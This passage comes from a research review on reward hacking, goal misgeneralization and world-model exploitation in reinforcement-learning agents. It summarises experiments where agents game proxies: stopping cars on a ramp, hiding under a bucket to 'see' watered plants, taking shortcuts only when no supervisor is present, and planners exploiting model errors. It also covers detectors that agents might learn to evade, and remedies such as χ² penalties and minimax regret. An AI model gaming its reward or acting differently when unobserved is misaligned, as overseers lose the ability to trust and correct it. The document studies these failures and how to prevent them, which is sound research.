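| Insulin | Health risk used in place of the cost of treatment | Yes | No |

The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those it fell abruptly at a certain network size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. The clearest one involves cars joining a highway from a ramp, with average speed as the proxy for short commutes. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other traffic slightly, but agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed because cars on the highway greatly outnumbered those waiting to join, but the people on the ramp never completed their commutes. A safety test on the smaller agents would have given little warning of this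 behaviour.

The COVID-19 result depends more than the ramp result on the researchers' choice of true reward. The larger agents imposed restrictions earlier, and on average they kept both intensive-care use and restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as worse because restrictions without visible signs of illness might provoke public unrest. Many people would probably prefer the larger agents' policy, and giving political cost a different weight could reverse the ranking. The ramp result doesn't have this problem, since hardly anyone would want a traffic system that leaves some drivers stranded.

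In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the ordinary game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which also raised the game score. Optimising a flawed reward is therefore not always harmful. But some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game kept running, so they survived without flying anywhere.

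Pan and colleagues also varied other kinds of capability, each in one environment. With more training on the Riverraid proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, the true reward first rose along with the proxy reward and then fell. Larger networks had not caused such a fall with that proxy, so one kind of improvement may do harm even where another did not. In the traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. More COVID-19 testing, which gave the agent better information, had a similar but smaller effect. These last two results are weaker evidence that agents were exploiting the proxy, because the better-equipped agents did not clearly score higher on it.

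Most of the proxies would have looked reasonable to a designer who tested them on an early agent, because the proxy and true rewards rose and fell together. The researchers measured the correlation between the two over 30 runs, once early in training and once when the agent was earning its highest proxy reward. The correlation dropped with training but usually stayed strongly positive. It was negative in only one environment, the highway merge with average speed as the proxy.

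This study used only model-free agents, so it does not test whether planning would have the same effect. But Pan and colleagues define optimisation power broadly, as the range of policies an agent can effectively search, and a planner that compares more action sequences searches more widely. Stopping on the ramp would maximise average speed whichever method found it.

### Tests with a hidden score

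Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built small environments that make it easy to measure the gap between an agent's reward and its designers' intentions. Each is a grid of at most ten by ten cells, on which the agent moves one cell at a time. The agent receives a reward, but it never observes a second function, which measures how well it does what the designers want.

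Two of the environments test for reward gaming. The first is a miniature version of CoastRunners. The agent should sail clockwise around a track, and it earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction. The hidden score counts its net progress around the track. An agent can earn as much reward by stepping back and forth over one arrow, so the reward favours neither cheating nor sailing around the track.

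In the second, the agent waters tomatoes by walking over them, and at every step each plant has a 3% chance of drying out. The reward depends on how many plants look watered to the agent, while the hidden score counts how many are actually watered. If the agent steps on the cell containing a bucket, it puts the bucket over its head and sees every plant as watered.

The researchers trained two model-free agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps. In both environments, the agents earned high reward but did badly on the hidden score. They moved back and forth on the track in one and stayed under the bucket in the other. In a related test, a supervisor was present in half the episodes, and stepping on a certain tile brought a penalty only in those episodes. Both agents learned to take the shortcut over the tile when the supervisor was absent.

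These results need careful interpretation because Leike and colleagues designed the loopholes and expected the agents to use them. They also acknowledge the objection that the tests are unfair. An agent with only the reward to go on can't distinguish the bucket, which is a cheat, from a sprinkler that waters all the plants at once, which would be a clever solution. They answer that designers of real systems will make such mistakes anyway, so agents should be able to follow the intent of an objective. They add that an agent has no incentive to correct a flawed reward, whereas an agent that copes badly with new surroundings loses reward, so further training pushes it to improve.

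The tomato problem could also arise in LeCun's design. His intrinsic cost would depend on the perception module's estimate of the state of the world, so an agent might lower the cost by spoiling its own view. Hard-wiring the cost term would not prevent this. A world model might prevent it by keeping track of the plants the cameras could no longer see, because the planner would then predict that they dry out while the bucket is on.

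### Remedies in these agents

OpenAI proposed several ways to stop the CoastRunners boat from circling. The agent could learn from human demonstrations, since nearly everyone who plays the game tries to finish the race. It could also train on many similar games and infer that the goal of a race is usually to finish. OpenAI warned that such inferences can also be wrong. An agent might learn from racing games that leaving the road carries only a small penalty, then apply this where leaving the road is dangerous.

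Christiano and colleagues ran a more direct test of the proposal to use human feedback, though with simulated judgments that always favoured the clip with the higher true reward. They compared agents that received new judgments throughout training with agents that received them only at the start. The second group did poorly. As these agents improved, they reached situations that the reward predictor had never seen. In Pong, they sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same volley over and over. Continued feedback can correct such errors, but people must keep watching and understand what they see.

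Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies automatically. They chose a small agent that behaved acceptably as the trusted policy, then measured how differently another agent would act in the same situations. For each of five tasks, they had 10 to 23 policies, which one of the researchers had labelled acceptable or problematic. They scored a detector by the probability that it would rate a random problematic policy as more unusual than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. The best result was 88.9%, but each of the three detectors scored below 60% on at least one task. The researchers caution that if training penalises whatever a detector flags, the agent may learn to evade the detector.

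Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build the comparison with trusted behaviour into training. They require a proxy to have a positive correlation r with the true reward across the states and actions of a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. Reward hacking occurs when an agent optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does. The correlation requirement excludes cases such as an agent trained to maximise the opposite of the true reward. That agent would do terribly, but nobody would call it reward hacking, because the objective never looked like a good one.

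The definition explains how average speed could seem a good objective for traffic. When people drive normally, faster traffic means shorter commutes. Drivers almost never stop indefinitely on a ramp, so the base policy provides almost no information about whether higher average speed still means shorter commutes when they do. An optimiser can bring about those situations.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that an agent can limit this risk by staying close to the base policy. Their bound is

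gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward. The term χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the agent's pattern of states and actions differs from the base policy's, and is zero if they match. Suppose r is 0.8 and the agent gains 1 on the proxy. If χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least (1/0.8) × (1 − 0.6) = 0.5. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward might have fallen. The bound applies only if the base policy has some chance of doing everything the agent does.

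Chatbot developers already use a related penalty when training on human feedback, but it compares only the choice of action in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this is too weak for longer tasks. In the insulin simulator, a policy that usually gives slightly less insulin than the base policy looks almost identical at each step, but over time the small differences take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Their method therefore also penalises unusual states. A second neural network learns to distinguish the agent's states and actions from the base policy's, and the agent loses reward where the difference is large.

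The following table shows the true reward in four environments. Each figure is the median of five training runs, and higher is better. The last environment is a version of the tomato task.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy without a penalty | Penalty on actions only (the usual kind) | χ² penalty on states and actions | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
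| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every agent did much worse than the base policy. The penalty on states and actions prevented this in all four environments and improved on the base policy. The usual penalty also prevented it, but in the pandemic and insulin simulators the agents then did only about as well as the base policy. The problem in the insulin simulator does not depend on one choice of values. Agents exploited the gap between the proxy and the true reward when Pan and colleagues used health as the proxy and cost as the true reward, and also when Laidlaw and colleagues used a proxy that put saving money on insulin first and made health the true reward.

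The table shows the method's best results, because the researchers tried several penalty strengths and reported the one that earned the most true reward. A designer who can't measure the true reward can't choose a strength this way. The theory does suggest a strength, but the designer would have to estimate r to use it. The χ² penalty also worked reasonably well across a wider range of strengths than the usual penalty.

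The method also needs a base policy that already behaves acceptably, and it limits how far an agent can depart from that policy even when departing would be better. In traffic and insulin control, the χ² penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement possible with training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator it achieved about 11%, and the best of the other penalties achieved only about 20%.

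## What did agents do when the reward was right but training left the goal ambiguous?

An agent that learns the wrong goal from a correct reward earns a low score once its surroundings change, unlike the boat in CoastRunners, which earned a high score by doing the wrong thing. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports the first experiments designed to show this failure. Other researchers have since repeated some of these experiments, looked inside one of the networks and tried several remedies.

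### The coin that moved

CoinRun is a platform game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps, with only the screen image as input. The levels varied so much that an agent could not succeed by memorising a few sequences of moves, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

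For the test, the researchers put the coin in random reachable places. The agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. In training, "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" had earned the same reward, so the reward had not pushed the agent towards the goal its designers intended.

An agent that always heads right will sometimes run into the coin by accident, so the researchers worked out how often an agent would hit a coin it couldn't see. Their agents hit the visible coin more often than that, so seeing it still had some influence. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, DeepMind researchers repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and found that making the coin visible barely changed their agent's score.

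When the coin stood in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for it far more reliably in the test, and more variety helped further. The DeepMind team found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level during training was enough for agents to find it anywhere in the test.

### Telling a wrong goal from no goal

An agent that misses the coin might be pursuing something else, or it might simply be lost. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* separates the two by comparing two explanations of the agent's path, τ. One explanation is that an "agent" produced it, meaning something that acts to maximise some reward function R. The other is that a "device" d produced it, meaning a policy that follows a rule without aiming at anything. The probability of the path under each explanation is

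p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R), summed over all candidate reward functions R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d), summed over all candidate devices d

where η is the weight that each candidate has before anyone sees the path. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward in the test is low and, on average over the paths the policy takes, p_agent is greater than p_device. In other words, some goal explains the behaviour better than aimless rule-following does, but it isn't the goal that the designers rewarded.

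The researchers tested this definition on paths they had scripted in a 20-by-20 grid. Some paths led straight to the goal, and others led straight to where the goal used to be. For both kinds, the method gave a probability of more than 99.9% that an agent had produced the path. For a third kind, which wandered at random until it crossed a memorised route and then followed it, the probability was about 7%. The method therefore correctly classified going to the wrong destination as pursuing a goal, and wandering as incompetence.

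The researchers could do this calculation because they could list every cell as a candidate goal. Nobody can list every candidate goal for a video game, let alone for the real world. So for CoinRun and the other games, the researchers argue more informally that a plausible wrong goal fits what the agent did.

They also name two conditions necessary for the failure. Training must be varied enough to give the agent robust skills, because otherwise it only memorises moves and fails in new surroundings. There must also be a proxy that matches the intended goal during training but not afterwards. Almost every real task meets both conditions, but the failure isn't guaranteed, because an agent may still learn the intended goal. Whether it learns that goal or the proxy depends on the inductive biases of the network and the training algorithm, meaning their built-in tendency to favour some solutions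 over others that fit the data equally well.

The researchers expect agents to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy is simpler to recognise or provides more frequent feedback. They compare this with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants. People mostly care about food and love instead, which correlated with having descendants for most of human history and are much easier to pursue from day to day.

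### Corners, gems and keys

The same study trained agents in a maze game, where a mouse has to find a piece of cheese. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When the researchers moved it, the mouse went to the corner anyway.

They then trained more agents with the cheese anywhere within a square region at that corner, using a larger region for each agent, up to 16 cells a side. Going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese, so an agent that relied on doing so lost some reward during training. To the researchers' surprise, agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, which shows that an agent can learn a proxy that matches the intended goal imperfectly.

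In another version, the mouse had to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, so it could not rely on location. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. In 102 trials, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time, excluding mazes in which it had to cross the red line on the way. Its training was consistent with seeking either lines or yellow things, so this counts as a failure only if the designers wanted lines, and as good generalisation if they wanted yellow things.

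In the last game, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so an agent did well by picking up every key it could find. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half of them were useless and the delay reduced its discounted return. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

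### The actor and the critic learned different things

The researchers trained all of these agents with proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm that trains an actor and a critic together. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates from the screen image how much reward is still to come. Training makes the actor more likely to repeat actions that turn out better than the critic estimated, so the reward shapes the actor partly through the critic.

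The researchers tested what the critic had learned in CoinRun by showing it 950 images from different stages of the levels, some with a coin and some without. Its reward estimates were much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin made no noticeable difference. The critic had learned to predict reward from the end of the level, where the coin had always been during training.

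To test whether the actor simply did what the critic rated highly, the researchers replaced the wall at the end of the level with one that the agent could walk through. The critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of this wall, where the coin usually stood in training. If the actor had been pursuing the same thing, the agent should have stopped there or turned back after passing through. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

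So the critic had learned something like "be at the end wall" and the actor something like "move right", even though they shared their image-processing layers. The researchers call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". A correct critic would therefore not guarantee a correct actor, whereas a planner that scored its plans with a critic would act directly on the critic's errors. The test also supports "move right" over "go to the tall wall", another description of the agent's behaviour that had fitted the earlier results.

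### Does the maze agent have one goal?

The definition of goal misgeneralization refers to a single behavioural objective. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined whether a single objective describes the mouse well. They took one of the networks from the original maze experiments, which had trained with the cheese anywhere in the top right 5 × 5 cells. They then collected 5,239 runs in mazes where the cheese was elsewhere and the routes to the cheese and the top right corner split at some point, so the agent had to choose between them.

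The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so it had not simply learned to go to the corner. It was not choosing at random either. It was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was closer to the corner, when it was fewer steps from the fork, and when it was closer to the fork in a straight line. A statistical model using these three distances predicted the agent's choice correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

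The influence of straight-line distance is odd, because the mouse can't walk through walls. Cheese just behind a wall may take dozens of steps to reach, so an agent that only wanted to get to the cheese efficiently would count steps. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of cheese, and that the network has several goals that depend on the context. That is a reasonable reading, but their model still mispredicted the agent's choice in more than one maze in six. A single rule that weighed nearby cheese against a general pull towards the corner might fit the choices about as well.

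The researchers also looked for the goal inside the network. About halfway through, the network represents the maze as 128 grids of numbers, called channels. In 11 of these, the high numbers followed the position of the cheese. To check that these channels affected behaviour, the researchers copied the channels' values from one maze into another. In 200 mazes, copying from a maze with the cheese in a different place changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes.

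The researchers could steer the mouse by changing just one number out of 32,768. When they raised one value in a cheese-tracking channel, the mouse often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit did not always work, especially for places far from the route to the top right corner, and real cheese put in the same place attracted the mouse more strongly than any of the edits. The network must therefore contain other mechanisms for finding cheese that they had not identified.

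In a different test, the researchers recorded how the network's internal values changed when they added cheese to a maze. Subtracting this difference usually made the agent behave as if the cheese were hidden, but adding it did not make the agent seek cheese more. A similar adjustment could strengthen the agent's tendency to go to the corner but not weaken it.

If the researchers are right, predicting an agent's behaviour may require knowing which goals it has learned and which situations bring out each one. The study shows that a learned policy can be partly understood even though nobody wrote its goal down. But it took a team of researchers to find part of one goal in a small network that plays a simple game.

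### When the agent's own behaviour changes its surroundings

In the experiments discussed so far, a researcher moved the coin or the cheese. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes two grid worlds in which the agent caused the distribution shift itself.

In Monster Gridworld, the agent earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, and a monster that runs into a shielded agent destroys both itself and the shield. The best strategy is to concentrate on shields while there are monsters around and on apples afterwards. One agent trained in episodes of 25 steps, usually too short to get rid of all five monsters, and then played for 200 steps. Once it had destroyed the monsters, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, although shields had never earned it points. Agents trained in 100-step episodes did not do this, because they had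 already experienced a world without monsters.

Like the mouse, this agent learned a goal somewhere between the intended one and the proxy. It picked up somewhat more apples and fewer shields than an agent that always preferred shields would have.

In Tree Gridworld, the agent earns a point for each tree it cuts down, and it learns continuously in a world that is never reset. New trees are less likely to appear when fewer are left. Under the researchers' formula, the chance is about 29% with nine trees standing, 9% with one, and one in a million with none. At first the agent was so bad at cutting trees that getting better always increased its reward. Then it became good enough to cut down nearly all of them, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers set the minimum growth rate to zero, the forest never recovered.

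Foresight might not have prevented this failure. A planner that knew the growth rule could predict the bare ground, but a learned world model would have had to learn that rule from experience, and the agent had hardly ever seen the grid with only a few trees on it until it became skilled.

### Following a partner who is always wrong

The researchers designed these grid worlds to produce the failure, so they are limited evidence of how often it happens. Another of their examples came from an agent that other DeepMind researchers had built for a different purpose. The agent moved through a simulated 3D landscape and had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, which changed each episode. It received a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, it sometimes had a partner that knew the order, so it learned to follow the partner and to remember the route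 after the partner had gone.

In the test, the agent's partner always went to the wrong sphere. The agent kept following it and was penalized repeatedly, doing much worse than an agent that moved at random, though it still steered well around the obstacles. For comparison, the researchers turned the agent's view of the world upside down, and it got stuck in one place, which is simply a loss of capability.

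The agent also received its most recent reward as an input, so it had information about the intended goal and could have noticed that something was going wrong. But its partner had never been wrong during training, so the agent had never had a reason to learn to stop following when it was penalized.

### The same failure in a system that searches

*Goal Misgeneralization* also gives a worked example with no neural network and no trial and error. An assistant books flights for a woman called Alice. It assumes she scores each flight by a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. It searches for weights that explain her past bookings, then books whichever flight scores highest.

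Alice's true weights are −1 for each unit of cost, −5 for a stop and −3 for flying at night. She once chose a non-stop night flight costing 7 units over a night flight with one stop for 4 and a day flight with one stop for 8. Under her true weights, the three flights score −10, −12 and −13, so the flight she chose scores highest. It also scores highest under weights of 1, −5 and 2, which give scores of 9, 1 and 3, but those weights describe someone who enjoys spending money and flying at night. Her other past booking also fits both sets of weights.

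The two sets of weights rank the options differently when Alice can choose between two non-stop flights. Suppose one leaves by day and costs 3, and the other leaves at night and costs 9. Her true weights score the day flight −3 and the night flight −12, while the wrong weights score them 3 and 11. The assistant's search works perfectly, so it finds the flight that scores highest under the wrong weights and books the night flight, which is worse for Alice.

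This example is hypothetical, and it shows only that such a failure is possible. But it is the example in this literature most similar to a planner with a learned cost function, because the assistant has an explicit objective that anyone can read and chooses by comparing the options against it.

It also suggests that the assistant could address the problem by keeping every set of weights that fits Alice's past choices and asking her whenever they would lead to different choices. The researchers discuss this idea for learning systems in general, and warn that a system which acts only when all the candidates lead to the same action may be too cautious to be useful. Averaging over the candidates avoids that, but the result depends heavily on how much each candidate counts at the start.

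### More varied training, and advice from a language model

Varying 2% of the levels was enough in CoinRun, but designers have to know what to vary. Many features of the world stay constant during training because nobody thinks of changing them. The DeepMind team imagines a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic that has learned to book restaurant tables, because its user always met her friends in restaurants. To include other cases in its training, its designers would have had to foresee a reason for her to stop meeting them there.

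Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used a language model for this job. They first repeated the maze experiment, with the cheese in corner regions of different sizes. For each size, they trained a second agent for two-thirds of the usual time, then showed GPT-4 Turbo some of its runs. In 80% of their queries, the model pointed out that the agent could not tell the cheese from its location.

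The researchers then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places and had the model choose between two runs, for about 1,800 pairs. They trained a reward model on these choices and used it for the rest of the agent's training in the original mazes. This improved the agent's test results for seven of the ten region sizes. It gave no improvement when the cheese had always been in the same cell, the case where the agent most needs help. In those training mazes, going to the cheese and going to the corner were always the same, so a better reward could not favor one over the other.

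### Training against the worst case

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) analyse why rare exceptions may not be enough, and propose a training method that looks for them. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the proxy there at the expense of the true goal. In the maze, these are mostly levels where the cheese is away from the corner.

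Suppose each maze is worth 1 point and 1% of the training mazes are distinguishing. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages about 0.99 points, compared with 1 for a mouse that always finds the cheese. Training never finds the best policy, and if it stops within 0.01 points of it, it may produce the corner-seeking mouse. If 95% of the mazes after training are distinguishing, that mouse averages about 0.05 points.

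Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and let ε be how far the average return may fall short of the best possible when training stops, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy that counts as good enough in training but pursues the proxy perfectly afterwards. Its return then falls short of the best possible by more than β × C, where β is the share of distinguishing levels after training and C is the minimum loss that pursuing the proxy can cause in a distinguishing level. The theorem shows that ordinary training permits this policy, but whether training finds it depends on the inductive biases.

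Their alternative uses regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level θ and the return that the agent's policy π actually gets:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ), with the maximum taken over all policies π′

In minimax regret training, an adversary chooses training levels to maximize the agent's regret, and the agent learns to minimize it. The adversary would give the corner-seeking mouse only mazes with the cheese outside the corner. The mouse's regret would then be 1 instead of 0.01, however rare such mazes were in the original collection.

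The second theorem is that a policy within ε of the best under this objective is within ε of the best possible return after training, for any mixture of levels the adversary could have chosen. A policy that can see which level it is in could in principle play every level perfectly, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on the adversary's worst mixture, and therefore on every other mixture. When the agent can't see the whole level, the guarantee weakens by the amount of regret that no policy could avoid.

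The guarantee holds only if the adversary can produce distinguishing levels and the reward in those levels is correct. The method therefore doesn't protect against a flawed reward like the one in CoastRunners. It also has to measure regret rather than just look for low scores, because an adversary that sought low scores could fill the training with unsolvable mazes.

The researchers tested the idea in three grid worlds. They compared it with domain randomisation, the standard practice of drawing training levels from a fixed distribution, and varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

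| Grid world | True goal | Proxy | Share of distinguishing levels that standard training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Compared with the 2% that was enough in CoinRun, these thresholds vary by a factor of ten, so a designer can't rely on a fixed amount of variety in training.

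Two existing methods served as the adversary. One stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them again. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to the stored levels. Both need a practical estimate of regret, which is the highest return the agent has ever achieved in a level minus its current return there. For comparison, the researchers also used a program that solved each level exactly, but such a program would not be available for most real tasks.

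In every grid world, regret-based training prevented the failure at some proportions of distinguishing levels where standard training did not. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some worked with fewer. ACCEL with the exact solver did well in all three worlds at every proportion above zero, down to one level in 100,000.

But ACCEL did worse than standard training in Keys and Chests when it used the practical estimate. The distinguishing levels there have few chests, so the agent seldom achieved a high return in them by chance. The estimate therefore did not capture how much better the agent could have done, and the adversary chose the wrong levels. The method's success in practice depends on knowing how well an agent could do in situations it has not yet mastered.

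When training contained no levels that distinguished the proxy from the true goal, ACCEL succeeded only if its random changes could create them. For tasks outside a game, the researchers suggest that a simulator or a learned world model could generate such situations. A world model might then help prevent goal misgeneralization, provided that its predictions are accurate in the rare situations where the proxy and the true goal call for different actions.

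### Agents with world models

None of the agents in these experiments planned with a learned world model, and a brief search found no later work that repeats the coin, maze or key experiments with agents that do. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies planning agents that propose their own intermediate targets, suggests that a component that evaluates the targets could reject badly generalised ones. But it presents this as a connection to the earlier research, and its methods were not designed around the distinction between wrong goals and lost skills.

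*AnyGoal* (2026) tests what happens to the world model itself when the goal changes. In one case, a world model was trained on Push-T, a task of pushing a T-shaped block, and then tested on Avoid-T, which requires only moving around. Its predictions were poor, even though every state and every action had appeared separately in training. In some regions, its predictions also changed too little when the action changed, which suggests that it had learned shortcuts from the training data rather than how the environment works.

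Such a shortcut resembles a proxy because it also fits the training data and fails elsewhere. But a planner that used this model would have the right goal and make wrong forecasts, so this would be a capability failure rather than goal misgeneralization.

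## What have agents that plan with a learned world model done?

A planner compares many possible plans and chooses the one with the best predicted outcome, so errors in its world model don't cause random failures. Sometimes it chooses a plan that looks best only because the model is wrong about it. Researchers call this model exploitation. They have observed it in agents that, like LeCun's proposed system, optimise against a learned model, so these agents are the closest existing evidence about how objective-driven systems might fail.

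### How a search finds the model's errors

A world model learns from recorded experience, and its predictions tend to be good in situations that resemble the recordings. Its training gives little reason to trust its predictions in unfamiliar situations. The planner passes over plans that the model underrates there, and it ranks bad plans at the top when the model overrates them.

Suppose a robot compares 100 plans. The model correctly predicts a cost of 10 for 99 of them. The last plan leads to a situation that the recordings don't cover, and the model predicts a cost of 2 when the real cost is 30. The model's average error across the plans is only 0.28, yet the planner chooses the worst plan. A planner that examined ten plans at random would miss the bad one nine times out of ten, so a more thorough search does more harm here.

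Model-free agents avoid this problem because they learn from rewards they have actually received. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) notes that control researchers wrote about exploiting uncertain models in the 1990s, although the phrase "model exploitation" became standard only after two deep learning papers from 2018 and 2019. It calls a world model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment, and it proves that almost any imperfect model is exploitable when the agent can choose from a wide enough range of policies. Experiments are needed to determine how much harm this does in practice.

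### Monsters that never fired

In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to play a level of the video game Doom without letting it practise in the game. Monsters throw fireballs from the far side of a room, and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

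The researchers recorded an agent moving at random in the real game. One network learned to compress each image into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next image's 64 numbers and whether the player would die. Together, the two networks simulated Doom. The researchers then used an evolutionary search to train a very small policy inside this simulation. The search tested 64 versions of the policy at a time, ran each for 16 games, and moved towards the versions that survived longest.

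In early runs, the agent found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all during some games. When a fireball began to form, the agent made it disappear by moving in a certain way. No moves in the real game have these effects. The policy took the prediction network's internal values as an input, which made such moves easier to find. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to letting a player see and manipulate the memory of the game engine.

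To address this, the researchers made the simulation less predictable. The model predicts a range of possible next states and draws one at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. The researchers trained agents at five temperatures and then tested them in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
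| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the agents scored almost perfectly in the model but slightly worse than random play in the real game. At 0.10, the agent did not have to search for an error to exploit, although these results look like the most extreme exploitation in the table. With so little randomness, the model never moved from a state in which the monsters held their fire to one in which they shot. The monsters therefore never fired, whatever the agent did, and the agent had nothing to learn from.

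At a temperature of 1.15, the simulation was harder than the game, and the agent scored higher in the real game than in the model. Higher temperatures added too much randomness for the agent to learn the task well. Scores in the model were highest at the lowest temperature, so choosing the right setting required tests in the real game.

Like the agent in Dreamer 4, this agent used the model for practice and then acted directly on its policy, without planning while it played. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the case as an agent optimising against the quirks of a neural network. That description fits a planner at least as well, because a planner optimises against the network every time it chooses an action.

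### A ball through the bottom of a cup

In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) tested planners in the strict sense on five simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, spinning an object with a finger, swinging a ball on a string into a cup, walking on two legs, and getting a humanoid body to stand. For each task, they trained world models on 500 recorded episodes, which ranged from random movements to expert behaviour. A planner then used the models to choose actions, replanning up to 100 times a second. As a control, they also ran the same planner with the simulator itself in place of the learned model, to separate the effects of an inaccurate model from those of a weak planner.

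The learned models worked nearly as well as the true simulator on four of the tasks, but they all failed on the humanoid. The planner found action sequences that the model predicted would make the body float in mid-air, and it overestimated the reward at almost every time step.

In the cup task, a common failure was that the planner tried to pass the ball through the bottom of the cup. When the researchers tested the model on ordinary sequences of actions, it correctly predicted that the ball would bounce off the cup. But the planner's search found a sequence for which the model predicted that the ball would go through. Testing the model on typical behaviour would therefore have missed the error that caused the planner to fail.

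Lutter and colleagues also compared the reward the planner predicted with the reward it received. The planner rarely overestimated the reward when it used the true simulator, but it often did with learned models, especially in tasks where two moving bodies touch. Outside the humanoid task, however, the most common difference was close to zero.

A model's average prediction error was a poor guide to how well a planner would do with it. Training models to predict further ahead kept lowering the average error, but with very long training horizons the planner earned less reward in the finger and cup tasks. In the cup task, the planner did well only with a model that moved time forward in coarse steps, even though that model's error was about ten times larger than the error of models with finer steps. The planner needed a model in which the ball could not pass through the cup, but it did not need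 to know exactly how the ball would bounce. Since LeCun's world models also learn by reducing prediction error, lower error alone would not show that a planner can use them safely.

### Grasps that succeeded only in the model

In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (August 2026), Sommer and Schilling found the same kind of error in two world models that LeCun helped develop, LeWorldModel and PLDM. They tested a planner called RP1 on both. RP1 is a neural network that starts from an empty plan. The world model predicts where the plan leads, and a critic estimates how many steps would then remain to the goal. RP1 uses the estimate to revise the plan and repeats this eight times.

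In one task, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a cube and put it somewhere else. When RP1 failed at this task with LeWorldModel, the arm had often closed its gripper without touching the cube, and the model had predicted that the cube would attach to the arm anyway. These failures occurred even though RP1 kept every action within a range based on the recorded ones, a precaution meant to keep its plans where the model is reliable.

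The researchers corrected the model, because the search was already finding plans that scored highly under the model and a better search could not have solved the problem. They ran the planner in the simulator and collected 3,600 episodes, including its failures. They trained the model further on an equal mix of these episodes and the original recordings, then retrained the planner on the corrected model. They did this twice and reported the round that did better on a separate set of tasks.

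| World model | Success before | Success after | Adjusted success before | Adjusted success after | Rounds of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 92.7% | 95.0% | 83.4% | 88.6% | One |
| PLDM | 85.3% | 93.3% | 66.6% | 84.8% | Two |

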